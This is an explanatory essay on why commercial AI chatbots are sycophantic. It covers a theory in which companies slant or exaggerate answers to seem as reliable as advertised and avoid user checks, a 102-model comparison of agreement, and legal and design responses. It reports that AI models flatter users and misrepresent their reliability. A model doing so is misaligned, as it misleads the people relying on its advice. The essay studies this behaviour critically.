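*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents the newest of these theories, in which a company advertises what its AI model does best, such as advanced mathematics. A user with a question about something else doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable there. The company gains nothing from agreeing with her, but competition directly gives it a motive to make her think the model is equally reliable, because otherwise she may leave for a rival.

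Suppose the user asks how many hours' notice people expect before a friend cancels dinner. She expects the answer to be 2, and the evidence the model has found points to 12. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the two, and Cheng and Reshidi measure precision by how far the estimate moves from her expectation towards the evidence. A model with a precision of 0.9 would estimate 11 hours, and one with 0.5 would estimate 7. Suppose also that the company advertises a precision of 0.9 but the model achieves only 0.5 on questions about friendship.

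The company decides in advance, through training, how the model turns its estimates into answers. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. If the model estimates 7 hours and the user expects far fewer, an answer of 5 would be sycophantic and 9 would be exaggerated.

If the user never checks answers, the company has an incentive to exaggerate them. A reliable model gives more weight to its evidence, so its answers tend to differ more from what users expect. To look equally reliable, the weaker model has to multiply the gap between its estimate and the user's expectation by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34. It would answer 8.7 hours instead of 7.

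Checking an answer reveals how far it was from the truth. This hurts the weaker model even when it has been honest, because its honest answers tend to be further off. The uncertainty left after a model has given its best estimate is proportional to one minus its precision, so here it is five times as large as advertised (0.5/0.1 = 5). The average cost of a check to the model's reputation is

½ × (5 − 1 − ln 5) ≈ 1.2

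measured in log odds. A loss of 1.2 divides the odds that the model is as good as advertised by about 3.3. A user who thought there was a 50% chance of that would typically drop to about 23% after one check.

Now suppose the user checks a fixed share of answers, regardless of what they say. The cost of 1.2 per check falls equally on every answer, so the company can't avoid it by changing what the model says. Checking still discourages exaggeration because it exposes the added error, but for a small exaggeration this penalty is tiny compared with the benefit of looking more reliable. Regular checking therefore reduces exaggeration without eliminating it.

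| Share of answers checked | Best exaggeration factor | Answer when the estimate is 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 8.7 hours |
| A quarter | 1.17 | 7.8 hours |
| All | 1.07 | 7.3 hours |

Most people probably accept the answers they expected and check only the ones that surprise them. This can be sensible for, say, an employee who gets blamed only for mistakes that depart from the usual practice.

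When people check this way, the company can avoid checks by keeping answers close to what users expect. Suppose the user would check an answer of 7 hours half the time and an answer of 6 hours 40% of the time. The expected loss from checking is 0.60 (0.5 × 1.2) if the company answers 7. If answers to such questions typically differ from the user's expectation by about 8 hours, the expected loss from answering 6 is about 0.51, including the chance that a check exposes the shading. The company still has a reason to prefer bold answers, so sycophancy is the better strategy only if the chance of a check rises steeply enough as answers become more surprising.

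Sycophancy doesn't require unusual user behaviour when the precisions are 0.5 and 0.9. Cheng and Reshidi's condition implies that some answers will be sycophantic even if the user checks up to three-quarters of the answers she expected, as long as she checks nearly all the others and her checking rate changes abruptly between the two. In their main example, the advertised precision is 0.97, the actual precision is 0.3, and users never check more than a quarter of answers. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates the rest.

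Under this theory, developers could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have a commercial reason to slant answers towards what users expect. Sycophancy fades as a model becomes as reliable as advertised, but it can return if the company then advertises even higher reliability.

The theory seems to suit estimates better than verdicts. It assumes that a check reveals the truth, but users can rarely check whether they were wrong to cancel. The theory predicts exaggeration when users check nothing, yet relationship advice was among the most sycophantic in Anthropic's data. Gentzkow and Shapiro's version fits that case better because it concerns questions with two possible answers, where giving the unexpected one makes a source look worse. Cheng and Reshidi also offer no evidence that companies choose such a policy, though training on users' reactions could produce one without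 anyone planning it.

### A comparison of 102 AI models

If competition kept pushing companies towards more agreement, newer models should agree with users more than older ones do. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this on 102 further models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They sent each model the 60 opening messages from their experiment, which covered 30 decisions with one message for each of two leanings. Another AI model counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

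All 102 models raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version instructed to be more sycophantic. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Sycophancy fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766), with an implied margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so a rise of more than about 1.4 points a year is unlikely.

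The comparison covers only the first reply, whereas people often press a chatbot for agreement later in the conversation. It also concerns decisions such as how much to save, and trends in advice about quarrels could differ. For example, Anthropic halved sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice between two versions, and a test about savings might not detect that change. Every model got the same standing instructions, so the results don't reflect the instructions or memory features that companies add to their own products. The averages also give a little-used model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

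The flat trend fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's account, in which new rivals lower the price but do not change the slant when readers think alike. Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect competition to reduce slant, but only where users compare answers or learn the truth. Cheng and Reshidi's theory makes no clear prediction, because AI models have become both more capable and more impressively advertised since 2024, and these changes have opposite effects.

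### Restraint or the level users prefer?

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version shows that companies could easily make their models more agreeable. Companies haven't done so, but this doesn't show that they would give up popularity to avoid sycophancy. Participants slightly preferred the ordinary version, so a company that cared only about popularity would have made the same choice.

Real restraint would mean offering less agreement than users like. Under the newspaper formula, moving the answer about the cancelled evening from the preferred 2.5 down to 1.5 raises the person's displeasure only from 75 to 79, but moving it all the way to the truth raises it to 100. A company can therefore be slightly more candid than its users would like and lose hardly any of them. Being much more candid would drive more of them away, especially if rivals don't do the same.

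A company could tell the two explanations apart by giving some users a version that agrees slightly less. If they like it less, the current model agrees no more than they prefer, and if they like it more, the current model agrees more than they prefer. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with a clearly more objective version, so for policy discussions the market hasn't gone far below what users like. Their study didn't test a smaller change.

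It's also possible that nobody chose the current level of agreeableness. The 17 companies train their systems so similarly that they may not have made independent decisions. And some of the lean towards the user is reasonable. If someone says they are inclined to give money to a stranger, the reasons for giving are relevant to them, and listing an equal number of reasons on each side wouldn't necessarily be the best advice.

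Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that users prefer affirmation to disapproval, write that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish". That is compatible with the flat trend. Users dislike being told they were wrong but have a limited appetite for extra praise, which discourages companies from making chatbots either much more candid or more flattering. Competition then keeps chatbots roughly as agreeable as they are now, which is good only if the current level of agreement does little harm.

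### Business customers and reputation

Businesses that buy AI have more reason to want accuracy than someone who has just had a quarrel. If a law firm uses an AI system to check contracts, every mistake hurts the firm, and it gets no pleasure from being agreed with. In the newspaper formula, raising the weight on distortion from 3 to 9 moves the preferred answer from 2.5 to 1. Medicine may be similar. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports researchers' concern that a sycophantic system could confirm a doctor's first hunch when it should encourage further investigation.

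Business demand for accuracy may not help people who ask AI systems for personal advice, such as about their friends. A company can sell the same model with strict instructions to law firms and friendly ones to everyone else. Even within a firm, employees may prefer a system that praises their drafts, and their managers may ask them which one to buy. Business demand would help private users most if developers found it easier to train accuracy into the model than to add it for particular customers.

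Reputation works best against flattery that people can see. Users quickly noticed when ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas, but someone who gets five reasons why cancelling was fine and one why it wasn't may never notice that other reasons are missing. Public tests could reveal this slant by comparing many answers at once. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, a published test acts like a rival newspaper that exposes a false report. Companies now want to be known for candour, at least when they respond to journalists. O'Brien notes that when Myra Cheng and colleagues' study appeared in *Science*, none of the companies directly commented on it, but Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

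### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits could make some kinds of agreement expensive for AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts and that the company designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Social media companies have already lost comparable cases. O'Brien reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to children who used their services, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health.

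These cases give companies a strong reason to prevent disasters but only a weak one to prevent everyday flattery. People are unlikely to sue over a friendship that ended after a chatbot took their side in a disagreement. The loss is hard to value, the friendship might have ended anyway, and they may still think the chatbot was right.

Rules on companion chatbots have a similar gap. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and must remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators removed the part of an earlier draft that came closest to regulating the commercial motive for agreement, which would have restricted reward techniques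 that encourage people to use a chatbot more.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and reminders every three hours during long conversations that the user isn't talking to a human. The law doesn't limit how often a chatbot can agree with someone, and the three-hour reminders do little for a person who asks one question about a friend and leaves after five minutes.

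In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to young people. The orders don't restrict how the companies design their products.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that persuaded a vulnerable person to stop taking essential medicine, but almost certainly not one that told a user that their friend had overreacted.

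A law against excessive agreement would be hard to write, because the same answer can be flattery in one case and true in another. Regulators could more easily require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results, much as American companies have to disclose a change of auditor. Companies would still decide how agreeable to make their chatbots, but customers and journalists could compare them.

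### Letting users choose a style

Many companies could avoid deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be by letting users decide. OpenAI already offers preset styles for ChatGPT and added one called Candid in November 2025. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a slight majority favored the sycophantic chatbot, regardless of what they had discussed or which chatbot they had tried first. A menu of styles would therefore help the large minority who want something else, but many others would use it to get more agreement.

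Conlon and Schwardmann's figures allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If 55% of people chose the more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the user's side, and the rest chose an evenly balanced one, the average would be about 65%. That is close to the ordinary chatbot's 62%, but the people who most wanted agreement would get more of it, and they may include those it harms most.

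Some users also distrust the settings they already have. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some ChatGPT users felt that customising the chatbot to flatter them less made it less intelligent overall. Many believed that OpenAI had made it agreeable on purpose to keep people using it and attract subscribers, a belief that gives them little reason to expect settings to change much.

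When people choose a chatbot's style may matter as much as which styles are on offer. Someone who has just had a quarrel is in a poor position to decide how much criticism they want to hear. If they had chosen a candid style earlier, while calm, the chatbot could keep using it after the quarrel unless they deliberately turned it off. In the terms Kleinberg and colleagues use, this lets the person's reflective side choose for the impulsive one.

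A menu should also let users choose how warm the chatbot sounds without changing which facts it mentions. If the options are "supportive" and "blunt", a person who wants kindness has to accept agreement along with it. For example, Cinoo Lee, one of Myra Cheng's co-authors, described to O'Brien a chatbot that validates how the user feels and also asks what the other person might be feeling.

Developers could make some improvements without asking users to choose anything. O'Brien describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that found a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. The chatbot would change "My friend is overreacting about tonight" to "Is my friend overreacting about tonight?" before answering, and its reply could still be as warm as the user liked.
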